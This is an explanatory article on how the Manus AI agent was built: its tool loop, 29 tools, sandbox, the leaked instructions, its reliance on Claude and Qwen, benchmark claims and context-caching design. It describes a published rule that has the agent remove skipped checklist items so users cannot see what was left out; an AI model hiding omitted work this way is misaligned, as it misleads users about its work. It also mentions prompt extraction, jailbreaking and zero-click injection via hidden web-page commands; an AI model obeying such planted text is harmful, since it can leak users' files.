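# How the Manus AI agent was built, and its reliance on Claude and Qwen models

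## What Manus is and what its makers said at launch

Manus is an AI agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and sees their results until a task is done. The start-up Butterfly Effect released it on 6 March 2025. A user types a request in ordinary language, and Manus works on it in a cloud computer, opening web pages and running code until it can return a finished file or website. Butterfly Effect runs Manus on other companies' models, and it trains no foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products are built) of its own, according to *Manus的生存悖论* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Within days of the launch, a user had published the agent's instructions, and the company's chief scientist had named Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen as the models behind it. People have argued since about how much of the product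 is Butterfly Effect's own.

### From a request to a dashboard

On its launch page, Manus (2025) offered step-by-step replays of finished tasks, including an analysis of Tesla's stock. The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025) reports that the system built an interactive dashboard from a written request and put it online at a public address. An enthusiastic early user tried a similar task on 8 March and estimated, in a post on X reproduced by the tutorial site FavTutor, that Manus had done about two weeks of professional work in about an hour. The post includes no check of the analysis.

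A chatbot would have answered the same request with only a few paragraphs about Tesla. Carnes makes the same distinction in *Learn to Build Automated Workflows with Manus AI*, where a chatbot types a reply and an agent runs the task. Both can use the same language model. The model only takes in and produces text, so an agent needs software around it to do things like open a browser.

When the request about Tesla arrives, the software assembles a text for the underlying model, the language model that makes the agent's decisions. This text includes the user's request and the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer wrote in advance. All the text the model receives when it chooses its next step is its context. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request for an outside program to do something, such as search for Tesla's latest quarterly results. The software runs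 the search and adds the results to the context, and the model produces another call. It might fetch share prices next and then write a short program to chart them. If that program crashes, the software adds the error message to the context as well, and the model's next call can contain a corrected version. The loop ends when the model signals that the job is done. In this case, the result is a live web page.

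People who tried the preview observed this pattern. In *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead*, Rai, Zhu and Chan (2025) quoted Yong Qian, the founder of OmniEdge, who said that Manus "creates a task list, performs each step one by one" and fixes problems as they arise.

Manus works in a sandbox, an isolated cloud computer, so a bad command cannot damage the user's own files. The user can also close their laptop and come back to finished work, a feature that Innovators Under 35's *Yichao “Peak” Ji* (2025) singles out.

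E2B, the company that supplies the sandboxes, says the Manus team first tried Docker, a common tool for running programs in isolated containers. According to E2B, Docker took 10 to 20 seconds to start and lacked the full operating system functions the agent needed to install applications and code packages. E2B says its own sandboxes start in about 150 milliseconds. E2B has an interest in making its product look better, but the agent's job does require a complete computer, because an agent that writes its own charting program has to be able to install what the program requires.

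Engineers call everything around the underlying model the harness, which includes the instructions, tools, memory, planning and sandbox. A company can write all of it without training a model. It can also fine-tune, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, such as good task plans, to fit it to a particular job. The result still depends on a model that someone else made. One company may therefore have built Manus's harness and another the model inside it.

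### Butterfly Effect and Monica

Xiao Hong, the founder and chief executive, became known for his tools for the Chinese messaging service WeChat. His Beijing company, Butterfly Effect, dates from April 2022, and a Singapore company of the same name followed in about 2023, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*. Butterfly Effect's earlier product was Monica, a browser extension that gave users access to several companies' models in one place, and early reports on Manus often call the company Monica. Ji Yichao, the co-founder and chief scientist, had sold an iPhone browser while at school and later built a search engine, Magi, on a custom language model.

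Ji thus had experience building language models, and the company chose to rely on outside ones for business reasons. Xiao explained the decision in interviews that ChinaTalk's *Manus* (2025) translated. In January 2024, he said that he would not consider working on large models without sufficient business scale, and that he was more interested in what he could build with them. He had watched the success of Poe, another product that put a single interface on other companies' models, and told investors that perfecting such a shell was still "a big deal".

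Work on Manus began in October 2024, after the team gave up on building a web browser with built-in AI. Zhuanfeng's *What Did Peak Ji Talk About Before Manus Was Acquired by Meta?* (2026), a blogger's notes on a long interview with Ji, gives several reasons for the change. Models small enough to run on the user's device were too much worse than the best cloud models. An AI that took over the computer also got in the user's way, and long tasks required keeping the computer awake. Meanwhile, the team noticed people who were not engineers using Cursor, an AI coding tool, for jobs unrelated to programming. They talked to the AI, and it wrote code only as a way to do those jobs. The team used that idea for Manus, hid the code and moved the browser to the cloud.

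Butterfly Effect aimed Manus at markets outside China because it relied on American models that were unavailable in China. Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startups Look Overseas to Cash In on More Mature Markets* (2025) reported that Manus was still available only overseas in July 2025. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy the company, but Chinese regulators blocked the deal in April 2026. By October 2026 Butterfly Effect was independent again and had raised more than US$500 million, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

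### The launch of 6 March 2025

A demonstration video came out on 5 March, a day before the release. It presented Manus as the world's "first general AI agent" and showed it screening résumés, researching property and analysing stocks, according to KrASIA's *The next DeepSeek?*. Ji, who introduced the product on screen, called it "truly autonomous" and promised "a glimpse into AGI", AIwire's *China’s Manus AI* (2025) reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can.

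The claim that Manus was "first" was somewhat exaggerated, because OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use feature, which let a model act through a web browser or a desktop, were already out. Its makers had a better case for the range of tasks it combined, since Manus could take a single request through research and coding to a published website.

Few people could test any of this, because the company admitted users by invitation only. Sellers reportedly asked 50,000 to 100,000 yuan for an invitation code, though ChinaTalk doubted whether anyone had paid that much. One software developer told Rai and colleagues that he had seen nothing like it among hundreds of AI tools, while Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called it "a half-finished product". Other users complained of slow service, crashes and factual mistakes. Zhang Tao, the product partner, conceded that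 the team had sized its infrastructure for demonstrations and that the current version was "still in its infancy".

The company disclosed little about the technology. The video attributed Manus's abilities to "several distinct models" without naming them. According to The Express Tribune's *Manus* (2025), the developers planned to release part of the system as open source later in the year. At launch, they published no code, weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) or detailed technical paper. The press was comparing Manus with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had startled American rivals that January. Rai and colleagues pointed out that DeepSeek had published papers on how its technology worked.

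### The GAIA scores

The only measurements the company offered were scores on GAIA, a test of practical assistant tasks. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, GAIA has 466 questions that require some mix of reasoning, web browsing and file handling. One question is how many patients were enrolled in a particular acne trial, as listed on a US government website. Another is how far the butterfat content of a pictured pint of ice cream is from the federal standard. Each question has a single short answer, and graders give no partial credit. The questions come in three levels. According to Princeton HAL's *GAIA Benchmark*, a very good language model should be able to solve level 1, while success at level 3 indicates a strong jump in capability.

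| GAIA level | Manus | OpenAI Deep Research | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% | 74.3% | 67.9% |
| 2 | 70.1% | 69.1% | 67.4% |
| 3 | 57.7% | 47.6% | 42.3% |

These numbers appear on a copy of Manus's launch page, and eWeek's *Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI’s?* gives the same numbers for levels 1 and 2. Deep Research, the main rival in the table, is OpenAI's agent for long research tasks. Both columns count a single attempt at each question, so they are comparable in that respect. Manus led by 12.2 percentage points at level 1 and 10.1 at level 3, but by only one point at level 2.

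The company ran the test on its own product. It said in footnotes that it used the standard mode and the configuration customers got, and that it took the Deep Research figures from OpenAI's blog. Neither footnote identifies the questions used. This matters because scores are harder to inflate, even by accident, on the 300 questions whose answers GAIA's organisers keep secret for the official leaderboard. The other answers are public. On launch day Liu (2025), in *New Chinese AI Agent Manus Is Said to Beat OpenAI's Deep Research*, could cite only the start-up's website for the result.

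The chart also exaggerated Manus's lead. The Decoder noticed that the axis began at 30% instead of zero. At level 3, Manus's score was about 21% higher than Deep Research's, but its bar was about 57% longer.

The scores are still informative about March 2025, but they are long out of date as a ranking. By 16 April 2026 the two best systems on Steel.dev's list had reached 92.36%, averaged over all three levels. The list gives Manus 86.5%, but that is its level 1 score alone and isn't comparable with other systems' averages. Another aggregator, Wizwand's *Assistant Tasks on GAIA (official)*, gives overall scores of 73.4% for Manus and 67.4% for Deep Research. GAIA now has a successor, Gaia2, which tests considerably more complex behaviour, according to Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE*.

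Most of the leading GAIA entries in 2026 combine models from several companies, and Steel.dev warns that a score usually cannot be credited to any one of them. Manus's results were hard to interpret from the start for a similar reason. A high score could reflect a clever harness, a strong underlying model or both, and readers could not separate the two without knowing which model Manus used. In its original article of 9 March 2025, The Decoder judged that Manus was probably built on existing language models, but the team had not yet said which ones.

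## What the files published in March 2025 show

Jian Liao, who was building his own browser agent, Pointer, asked Manus for the code that ran inside its sandbox, and Manus supplied it. KrASIA's *5 things to know about Manus, the AI agent everyone’s debating* dates his X post about it to 9 March 2025. He then put a set of files on GitHub under the name jlia0.

The most useful of these files are the instructions to the model and the definitions of its tools. Liao also posted a general first-person self-description, which gives tips on phrasing requests and lists limitations, one of which is that Manus cannot share its system prompts. The description reads like something Manus wrote when asked about itself, so it is weak evidence of how the product works.

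According to The Decoder, Liao concluded that Manus ran on Claude Sonnet, had 29 tools and used Browser Use, open-source software that lets a language model operate a web browser. Anyone can confirm the number of tools by counting the definitions he posted. But the posted instructions and definitions name neither Claude nor Browser Use, so his evidence for those must have come from somewhere else. ChinaTalk reported that Manus pointed to Claude when users asked for its system files. That alone would be weak evidence, because language models sometimes misidentify themselves, but Ji later confirmed that Manus used both Claude and Browser Use.

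The sandbox code is hard to read. Another GitHub user, whit3rabbit, published a partly decoded copy with a warning that it probably doesn't run.

There are good reasons to take the instructions in Liao's files seriously, although Ji said that prompts extracted from Manus were mostly the model's inventions. The instructions closely match the tool definitions. For instance, one rule requires the model to merge text files in "append mode", and the file-writing tool has a setting for that. They also fit a test Berlich describes in *The Chinese AI agent Manus brings web search*. When asked about its architecture, Manus named a planner module, a knowledge module and a data-source module, the same three that appear in Liao's files. This match could be misleading, since Manus can search the web and may have found the files there. The Ubuntu version is better evidence. Berlich's request mentioned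 Ubuntu 24.10, but Manus replied that it had checked the machine and found 22.04, the version given in Liao's files.

### The loop and the event stream

The instructions are for the executor, the part of Manus that talks to the user and calls the tools. Before each action, the executor receives the event stream, a running record of the task in chronological order. It then follows a loop of six steps:

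1. Read the event stream, especially the latest user messages and results.
2. Choose the next tool call.
3. Wait while the sandbox runs it and adds the result to the stream.
4. Repeat, with one tool call per round, until the task is complete.
5. Send the results to the user, with the files attached.
6. Go idle and wait for a new task.

The model must never respond in plain text. Even a message to the user has to be a tool call. This rule probably guards against a common failure in which a model describes the work instead of doing it.

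Because the model is limited to one call per round, it gets the result of each step before choosing the next. But the rules encourage it to chain several commands together in a single call, and one command can run an entire program that the model has written.

Most of the event stream consists of messages from the user, actions (the executor's tool calls) and observations (the results of those calls). The rest comes from parts of Manus that the executor does not control:

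- **Plan events** come from the planner, which breaks the task into numbered steps. Each update gives the current step, its status and a "reflection" on progress. The steps change if the overall goal changes, and the executor has to reach the last one before it finishes.
- **Knowledge events** contain advice on how to do particular kinds of work. Each item has a stated scope, and the executor should follow it only where the conditions apply.
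- **Data-source events** contain documentation for services that supply data directly to programs. The example in the files fetches the weather in Singapore.

There is also a catch-all category for anything else the system generates.

The data services are not among the 29 tools. To use one, the model writes a short Python program and runs it in the sandbox. Manus pays for the service, and the user does not need an account. The model should choose these services over web search, and web search over its own memory. It must not rely on the short extracts in search results and has to open the original pages.

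According to the instructions, the stream "may be truncated or partially omitted", so the model can lose access to earlier work. Berlich ran into what looks like a related problem when Manus stopped partway through writing a program. The file contained a notice that "only part of this file has been shown" to save context. Berlich blamed overloaded servers, but more likely the software had shortened a long file before showing it to the model, and the model copied the notice into its code.

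### The checklist

The executor also keeps a checklist in a file called todo.md, which it writes from the planner's steps. The checklist has more detail than the plan, but the plan takes precedence if the two disagree. The model must tick off each item immediately after completing it, and rebuild the list if the plan changes significantly. The checklist is required for tasks that involve gathering information. Butterfly Effect later replaced this method.

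One rule requires the model to check at the end that the checklist is complete and to remove any items it skipped. A user who opens the file afterwards will therefore see only completed items and can't tell from it what Manus left out.

### The 29 tools

| Group | Tools | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2 | Send the user an update, or ask a question and wait for the answer |
| Files | 5 | Read, write and edit files, search inside them, and find them by name |
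| Command line | 5 | Run a command, view its output, wait for it, type into a running program, or stop it |
| Browser | 12 | Open, view and restart pages; click, type, press keys, move the mouse, choose from menus and scroll up or down; run JavaScript and read the browser's log |
| Search | 1 | Search the web, optionally within a range of dates |
| Deployment | 2 | Give a program in the sandbox a temporary public address, or publish a website permanently |
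| Manus page | 1 | Turn a document into a page in Manus's own format |
| Idle | 1 | Signal that all the work is done |

Manus can handle many kinds of tasks because it uses a browser and a command line, which together can do most of what a person does at a computer. None of its tools is specific to a job like booking a flight or analysing a share price.

Browser tools make up the largest share of the list because web pages are awkward for a language model to use. The software gives the model a numbered list of the buttons, links and boxes visible on the screen, and the model clicks one by giving its number. If the software misses a button, the model can give the button's position on the screen instead. The software also tries to extract the text of the whole page, but if the extract is incomplete, the model has to scroll through the page.

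### A small task, step by step

The following example is based on the published rules, not on a recorded session. A user asks Manus for a web page listing the opening hours of three museums.

1. The user's message enters the event stream, and the planner adds a plan: find the hours, build the page, deliver it.
2. The executor calls `message_notify_user` to confirm that it has received the request. It then calls `file_write` to create todo.md.
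3. It calls `info_search_web` for the first museum. The results include an extract with the hours, but the rules don't allow the model to rely on it, so it opens the museum's own site with `browser_navigate`.
4. It saves the hours in a notes file with `file_write` and ticks off the item in todo.md with `file_str_replace`.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for the other two museums.
6. It writes the web page with `file_write`, starts a small web server with `shell_exec`, and opens the page in its own browser to test it.
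7. It calls `deploy_expose_port` to get a temporary public address. It sends this to the user with `message_ask_user` and asks whether to publish the page permanently.
8. The user agrees. The executor calls `deploy_apply_deployment`, sends the final address with `message_notify_user`, and calls `idle`.

Even this simple job takes more than twenty tool calls, and the model must reread the event stream before each one. If a museum's site failed to load, the model would first check that it had used the right tool and settings, then try to fix the problem, then try another method. It should ask the user for help only after several approaches have failed.

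### The sandbox

The files describe an ordinary Linux computer running Ubuntu 22.04, with internet access, Python 3.10.12 and Node.js 20.18.0, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser. The model has administrator rights, so it can install any software it needs. The machine is ready when a task starts, sleeps when inactive and wakes when needed.

Users can't connect directly to the sandbox's network, so Manus needs a tool to give its programs a public address. Users can still watch Manus work. Berlich could open a web version of the code editor VS Code and see the files Manus was writing, but could do little with them there.

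Each task gets its own sandbox, and Manus later said on its website that one sandbox does not affect other tasks. Berlich found that the separation was not complete within a single account. After an earlier task had run out of context, Manus could retrieve data from its stopped sandbox and continue working on it in a new one. Files from one task may therefore be accessible to the next.

### How much the user can oversee

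Most of the instructions are meant to keep the model working without interruption. It should run Linux commands with options that skip confirmation prompts. It can send progress updates freely, but should ask questions only when essential, because a question stops the work until the user answers. Its first reply must only confirm receipt of the request, so the user does not get a plan to approve before the work begins.

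Automatic confirmation is safer inside the sandbox because the user's own computer is not at risk. Many of these prompts come from routine jobs such as installing software, and an agent meant to work unattended would be of little use if it stopped at every one.

Buying something or submitting a form in the browser has effects outside the sandbox. Under the published instructions, the model should suggest that the user take over the browser "for sensitive operations or actions with side effects when necessary". The question tool has a setting for this, which a user might need when entering a password or paying for a ticket. But the files do not define sensitive operations, so the model has to judge which actions qualify. The clicking tool works the same way on a payment button as on any other. Butterfly Effect may have had further safeguards in software outside these files.

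Some rules give the user more control. The model has to answer a new message before it does anything else, so a user who is watching can correct it partway through. It also has to ask whether the user wants a website published permanently, although it can create a temporary public address without asking.

The instructions also have no rule about commands hidden in web pages. This is a serious gap because Manus reads pages written by strangers, and a page could contain a command to send the user's files elsewhere. *Manus Agent Security Risks*, a later rating by the security company Adversa AI, reports that researchers have carried out such attacks without the user clicking on anything.

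### Descriptions that go beyond the files

Several accounts from 2025 describe a more elaborate system than the one in Liao's files. According to KrASIA, the planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games, which explore many possible sequences of moves, estimate how each would turn out and spend more time on the promising ones. KrASIA also describes a separate validation agent that looks for inconsistencies, for example by triggering a review if a financial figure differs from industry benchmarks by more than 5%. It cites no evidence for either feature.

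*From Mind to Machine* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes a verification agent that checks the executor's work and can send a task back for replanning.

Liao's files show neither a tree search nor a verification agent. The planner outputs a single numbered list, with no alternative branches or scores. The executor does the checks the rules require, such as comparing several web pages and testing a website before delivering it. The event stream has no category for a verification agent's findings, though they could arrive under the catch-all category.

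This does not rule out either component. The files contain the executor's instructions but not the planner's, so they show what the planner sends but not how it produces that output. Some evidence suggests that the hidden parts did more than the files show. ZenML's *Building an AI Agent Platform with Cloud-Based Virtual Machines and Extended Context*, a summary of a talk about Manus, describes a planner agent that reasoned about which tool to use before every call. Liao's files mention planning updates, but not this step. The summary mentions 27 tools, close to Liao's 29, so it seems to describe much the same system. It provides no evidence of a tree search.

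Other claims conflict with the evidence more directly. Shen and colleagues describe a core language model trained on vast amounts of data, and suggest that the Manus team probably trained it with human feedback. Their account of how Manus works does not mention Claude, although Ji had named it as the main outside model. *Manus Autonomous AI Agent*, a report generated with OpenAI's Deep Research and published by renschni, describes specialised agents working in parallel, each in its own sandbox. The published loop has one executor making one tool call at a time. The report also says that Manus acts by writing Python code instead of calling fixed tools. The files support this only in part, because the model can write and run Python, but only through the file and command-line tools.

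## Ji Yichao's reply and the dispute over the word "wrapper"

Ji replied to Liao on X on 10 March 2025 and conceded the main point. ForkLog's *Breakthrough or Marketing Ploy* (2025) quotes him as writing, "We use Claude and various Qwen-finetunes." In the rest of his reply, which The Decoder summarised the same day, Ji explained some of the design and played down what Liao had found.

Ji said that the sandbox code was only lightly obfuscated (scrambled to make it harder to read) and served only to receive commands from the agents. The models that chose those commands ran elsewhere. Anyone who copied the code could learn what the sandbox was able to do, but not how Manus decided to use it.

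Ji described Manus as a group of agents in which users talk only to the executor. The executor has no access to the inner workings of the planner, the knowledge agent or the other components. He said this keeps the executor's context short, because it leaves out instructions meant for other agents. He also said that the prompts people got by jailbreaking Manus (tricking the model into ignoring its rules) were mostly hallucinations, because an executor asked for the planner's instructions doesn't have them and makes something up.

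KrASIA reported that Browser Use was one of many outside components in Manus, and Ji acknowledged that Manus would not exist without open source. He also promised, as quoted by The Wire China, that "we'll be open-sourcing quite a few good things in the near future."

### Which Claude, and what the Qwen models did

Ji identified the Claude model as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1". Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and an improved one that October. Some cloud providers called the second one v2, and many users called it 3.6. "v1" therefore most likely means the June model, which was almost nine months old when Ji replied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before answering, had come out two weeks before his reply. Ji said his team was testing it and that it looked promising.

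In the same exchange on X, Ji wrote that Manus needed a lot of auxiliary models because the team had only the first version of 3.5 Sonnet when it started building, and that version did not produce long chains of reasoning. The Decoder understood him to mean that Manus still ran on the first version in March. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who tried the product that week, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Why Manus Matters* that it used the October version. Ball cites no source, and Ji was in a better position to know. But Ji was describing the start of the project, so the team could have switched to the October version before the launch.

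Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, so other companies can download them, fine-tune them and run them on their own machines. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so customers send their text to Anthropic's service and pay for each use. Qwen was the natural choice if Butterfly Effect wanted to fine-tune a model for a narrow task.

Ji did not say what the Qwen models were used for. Ball, after using Manus, could not tell which model was doing what. Fortune (2025) also found it unclear how much of the work was Manus's own. A blogger quoted in an article on the Chinese portal NetEase guessed that Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) improved Manus's decisions.

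There are some indirect clues that Claude did most of the work:

- Manus paid Anthropic an average of $2 per task, according to two people with direct knowledge who spoke to Osawa, in *Salesforce and Manus Show the High Cost of Agents*. Ji later put a typical task at around 50 tool calls. If Claude made all of them, each cost about four cents. At Sonnet's price of $3 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), four cents paid for about 13,000 tokens of new input, or up to ten times as many at the discounted rate for text the service had recently processed. Those are believable sizes for an agent's context. Fewer calls with longer contexts would have cost the same, however, so the sum doesn't settle the matter.
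- On 11 March, the day after Ji's reply, Manus and Alibaba's Qwen team announced a partnership. Its aim, according to TechNode's *Manus partners with Alibaba's Qwen to expand AI capabilities* (2025), was to bring all of Manus's functions to Chinese models and computing platforms. Such a plan would make little sense if Qwen models already performed all of those functions.
- Ji's long technical article of July 2025 discusses the price of Claude Sonnet and never mentions Qwen.

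Ji's views on training may explain why the team used fine-tuning. In a post on Hugging Face, the site's co-founder Clément Delangue wrote that Ji had told him a model's ability to act as an agent might depend less on its basic capability than on alignment, meaning training it to behave in the desired way. Delangue compared this to the gap between GPT-3, which mostly continued the text it received, and its successor InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. On that view, a modest open model could become useful inside an agent after training on the right examples. Delangue does not say in the post what Qwen did in Manus.

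### Checking the reply

Ji's admission about Claude is credible, partly because it was awkward for the company. Anthropic does not allow the use of Claude in China, and Ball thought Manus's use of it might be as significant a piece of news as the product itself. Osawa's two sources also support the admission independently. The sandbox code could not have shown which model Manus used, since a program that only receives commands works the same way whichever model sends them.

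His account of hidden components also fits Liao's files, which lack the planner's own instructions. An executor without access to those instructions could not have output them.

It is harder to tell whether the planner was a separate agent. The files call it a "module", which could mean a second model with its own instructions, the same Claude model called with a different prompt, or partly ordinary software. Any of these could put a numbered plan into the event stream. E2B, the sandbox supplier, describes a planner agent that splits up each request and passes the parts to executor agents. E2B worked closely with the team, but its description appears in marketing material and gives no detail about the models.

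The weakest claim in Ji's reply is that the extracted prompts were mostly hallucinations, and the best evidence against it is his own article. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes the todo.md checklist and a rule that Manus must reply to a new message from the user before doing anything else. The team also deliberately started the names of all browser tools with `browser_` and those of command-line tools with `shell_`, according to the article. Liao's files contain the same checklist, rule and prefixes.

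The todo.md match is weak by itself, because users could see the file in the sandbox and a model inventing its own instructions might well have included it. A model could also have guessed the prefixes, which are fairly obvious names. But a model is unlikely to have guessed all of this and also produced rules that agree in detail with 29 tool definitions.

Ji may have been thinking of other prompts. Many people were trying to extract instructions from Manus that week, and those who asked about the planner probably did get made-up answers. His article also doesn't confirm much of what is in the files, including the exact wording of the rules and the names of most individual tools. The list of 29 tools may not have been fixed, since Ji writes that the team had tried loading tools on demand, so Liao could have received the set for one task.

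Ji's July article shared a good deal of what the team had learned, but it did not include the agent's code. Despite the promise of open-source releases, neither that code nor the fine-tuned Qwen models from March appear to be public.

### "Just Claude Sonnet + 29 other tools"

For many people, Ji's reply settled what Manus was. A popular Reddit thread was titled "Manus turns out to be just Claude Sonnet + 29 other tools", according to AINews' *not much happened today* (2025), an automated digest of online AI discussion. The title also compared Manus with Reflection 70B, a 2024 model whose developer had announced impressive scores that others could not reproduce. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #107*, called the launch "the Manus Marketing Madness" and wrote that there was "very little there there in that Claude wrapper".

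"Wrapper" is usually dismissive, and here it means a product that adds little to a model made by someone else. Ji had conceded that Manus used other companies' models, but it doesn't follow that Manus added little to them, and that claim needs its own evidence.

The comparison with Reflection 70B was unfair because Reflection's developer had presented it as a new model, so it mattered a great deal whether the model was what he said, while Butterfly Effect had presented Manus as an agent. Many commenters in the Reddit thread made this point, and some argued that "wrapper" needn't be an insult, because agents are meant to add useful functions to existing models. Others complained about the invitation codes and thought the company had kept its technology vague to create mystique. They had a point about the vagueness, since the launch video hadn't named the models.

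The company seemed comfortable with the label. According to the NetEase article, the team was open about relying on Claude and did not avoid the word "shell", the Chinese equivalent of "wrapper". Xiao had been defending shells to investors for more than a year by then. Ji had also learned the risk of training models from scratch. He writes that he did so at his previous start-up, and that those models became irrelevant overnight when GPT-3 arrived.

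Ball agreed with the critics about the technology. He saw no deep technical insight in Manus, only existing models and familiar agent-building methods, sold with a good marketing campaign. But he disagreed about the product, which he called the best general-purpose computer-use agent he had ever tried. He thought the models had been good enough for a product like this for some time, but he knew of nobody who had publicly built one. He considered Manus an achievement in diffusion, the work of turning an invention into something people can use, and thought AI researchers tended to look down on such work.

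Ball tested Manus himself on two tasks. It found and prepared a booking on the website of Amtrak, the American passenger railway, on its first attempt, while OpenAI's Operator had repeatedly struggled with the same site. Ball stopped before paying because he did not trust the company with his card details. He also saw Manus lose track of one task and get stuck in an endless loop on another.

The comparison with Anthropic's computer-use feature is more informative about the wrapper question, because that feature also ran on Claude. Ball found Manus better. If the two products used similar versions of Claude, Manus's advantage must have come mostly from its harness and the Qwen models, the parts critics had dismissed. But two tasks are too few to show much, and Anthropic offered its feature to developers as an early test version.

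For research, Ball preferred OpenAI's Deep Research "any day", because he thought none of the models inside Manus could rival o3, the OpenAI reasoning model behind Deep Research. His preference conflicts with Manus's own GAIA scores, but GAIA tests short answers, while Ball was judging whole reports, where a stronger model may matter more. A good harness apparently helped Manus more with booking a train than with research.

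Ball also thought Manus might not last. Earlier general agents such as AutoGPT had failed because the models were too weak, and narrower products, such as tools for analysing PDFs, had lost their purpose when AI companies built the same functions into their own systems. He expected the large companies to overtake Manus in the same way and suspected that people would soon forget about it. People had not forgotten it nine months later, when Meta agreed to buy its maker.

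### Tests by outsiders

Other early comparisons gave mixed results. Shawn Wang, who runs the Latent Space newsletter and community for AI engineers, said in ChinaTalk's *Manus a DeepSeek moment* that members had been running Manus and Operator side by side and that Manus "consistently came out on top". He did not say how many tests they ran or describe the tasks. Wang also said he was somewhat suspicious of the launch, with its invitation codes for influencers and breathless social media threads.

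Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch had a much worse experience in March 2025. He asked Manus to order a fried chicken sandwich from a highly rated fast-food restaurant that delivered to him. Manus crashed after about ten minutes. On the second attempt, it found a suitable sandwich but could not complete the order or give him a link to pay. When he asked it to book a business-class flight from New York to Japan, it returned links to airline and fare-comparison sites, some of them broken. It also failed to reserve a restaurant table, and stopped with an error half an hour into building a fighting game.

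Ordering a sandwich and booking a train are similar tasks, so the contrast between Wiggers's results and Ball's mainly shows how erratic the product was. Some failures may have had nothing to do with Claude or the harness. The company was short of servers that week, which could easily have caused a crash after ten minutes.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, offers a more systematic comparison. It covers 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and a human professional's finished work. AI systems attempted the same projects, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as good as the professional's.

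| System | Projects completed to an acceptable standard |
|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% |

Manus came first, but its 2.5% is six of the 240 projects and Claude's 2.1% is five, so its lead could easily be luck. The comparison also doesn't isolate what Manus's harness added, because the researchers gave the other models tools for working on a computer too, and Manus may have been using different models at that point from the ones in the table. The results also predate all the models released in 2026. At most, they count against the strongest version of the wrapper charge, since Manus did at least as well as the leading models did in the researchers' harnesses.

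### An investor's use for the label

Osawa noted that Manus paid Anthropic as much for each task as Salesforce charged customers for a task by its customer-service agent. Manus was not yet charging users and needed money. In April 2025, the American venture-capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company.

The following month, Semafor reported that the US Treasury was reviewing whether the deal fell under American rules restricting investment in Chinese companies that develop certain kinds of AI. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly approved the investment partly because Manus did not train its own foundation models, the same fact that critics held against the product. The fine-tuned Qwen models complicated this argument slightly, because fine-tuning is a form of training, but Alibaba had built the underlying foundation models.

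## How the design and the choice of models changed after March 2025

Butterfly Effect kept building Manus around other companies' models after the launch. In his July 2025 article, Ji wrote that the team had considered training its own agent model from an open-source one. He decided against it mainly because each round of training and testing could take weeks, while a change to the harness could reach users within hours. He also wanted Manus to improve whenever someone else released a better model.

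He gave a further reason in an October 2025 online talk, reproduced in *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*. The team had tried fine-tuning an open model on its own data, which Ji called "another trap". Training by trial and reward usually requires a fixed list of tools. When MCP, a standard way of connecting AI programs to outside tools, came out, Manus had to handle tools the team had not planned for, and a model trained on the old list would have been poorly suited to them.

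### What rereading costs

Most of the July article is about the context, the record of a task that the model rereads before each tool call. Ji says that because of this rereading, the model in Manus reads about 100 tokens for each one it writes.

Providers can charge less for repeated text because of the key-value cache. For each token a model reads, it computes numbers called keys and values, which it needs for processing later tokens, and the cache stores them. When a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored numbers for that text. Ji listed Claude Sonnet's prices as $3 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones.

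Suppose a task takes 50 calls, and the context starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 between calls. By the last call the context is 54,000 tokens long, and the model has read 1,475,000 tokens in total. Without caching, that costs about $4.43. With caching, the full price applies only once to each of the 54,000 tokens in the final context, which comes to $0.16. The other 1,421,000 tokens are repeats and cost $0.43, so the total is $0.59. The token counts are illustrative, and the costs leave out the model's output and any surcharge for writing to the cache.

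This saving is easy to lose, because a single changed token makes the cache useless from that point on. Putting the time, precise to the second, at the top of the system prompt would raise the cost back to almost the full $4.43. Manus therefore adds new text only at the end and avoids editing what is already there. Its software also has to write the same data in the same order each time, because some programming languages can shuffle the fields of a record.

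### Steering the model

The cache also affects how Manus controls its tools. The tool definitions sit near the start of the context, so removing a tool during a task makes almost the whole cache useless. It also leaves earlier calls to the missing tool in the record, which confuses the model.

Manus instead leaves every tool definition in place and blocks tools when the model is choosing one. A model picks each token by scoring all the possible ones, and the software can rule some out before the model picks. The software can also write the start of the reply itself. If the software begins a tool call with `browser_`, the model can only complete the name of a browser tool. The shared prefixes in Liao's files are there for this purpose. The same kind of control can make the model answer a new user message before doing anything else.

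For long tasks, Manus uses the sandbox's files as memory. The software can drop a web page's text from the context if it keeps the address, or a document's contents if it keeps the file path. Ji prefers this to summarising because nobody can predict which detail will matter ten steps later. Information can still be lost, since a web page may change before the model goes back to it.

Manus also rewrote todo.md to put the plan at the end of the context, where the model was less likely to lose track of it. Failed actions and their error messages stayed in the record so that the model was less likely to repeat a mistake. The team added small variations in wording and format to reduce repetition, because Manus tended, for example, to treat each résumé in a batch of 20 like the last.

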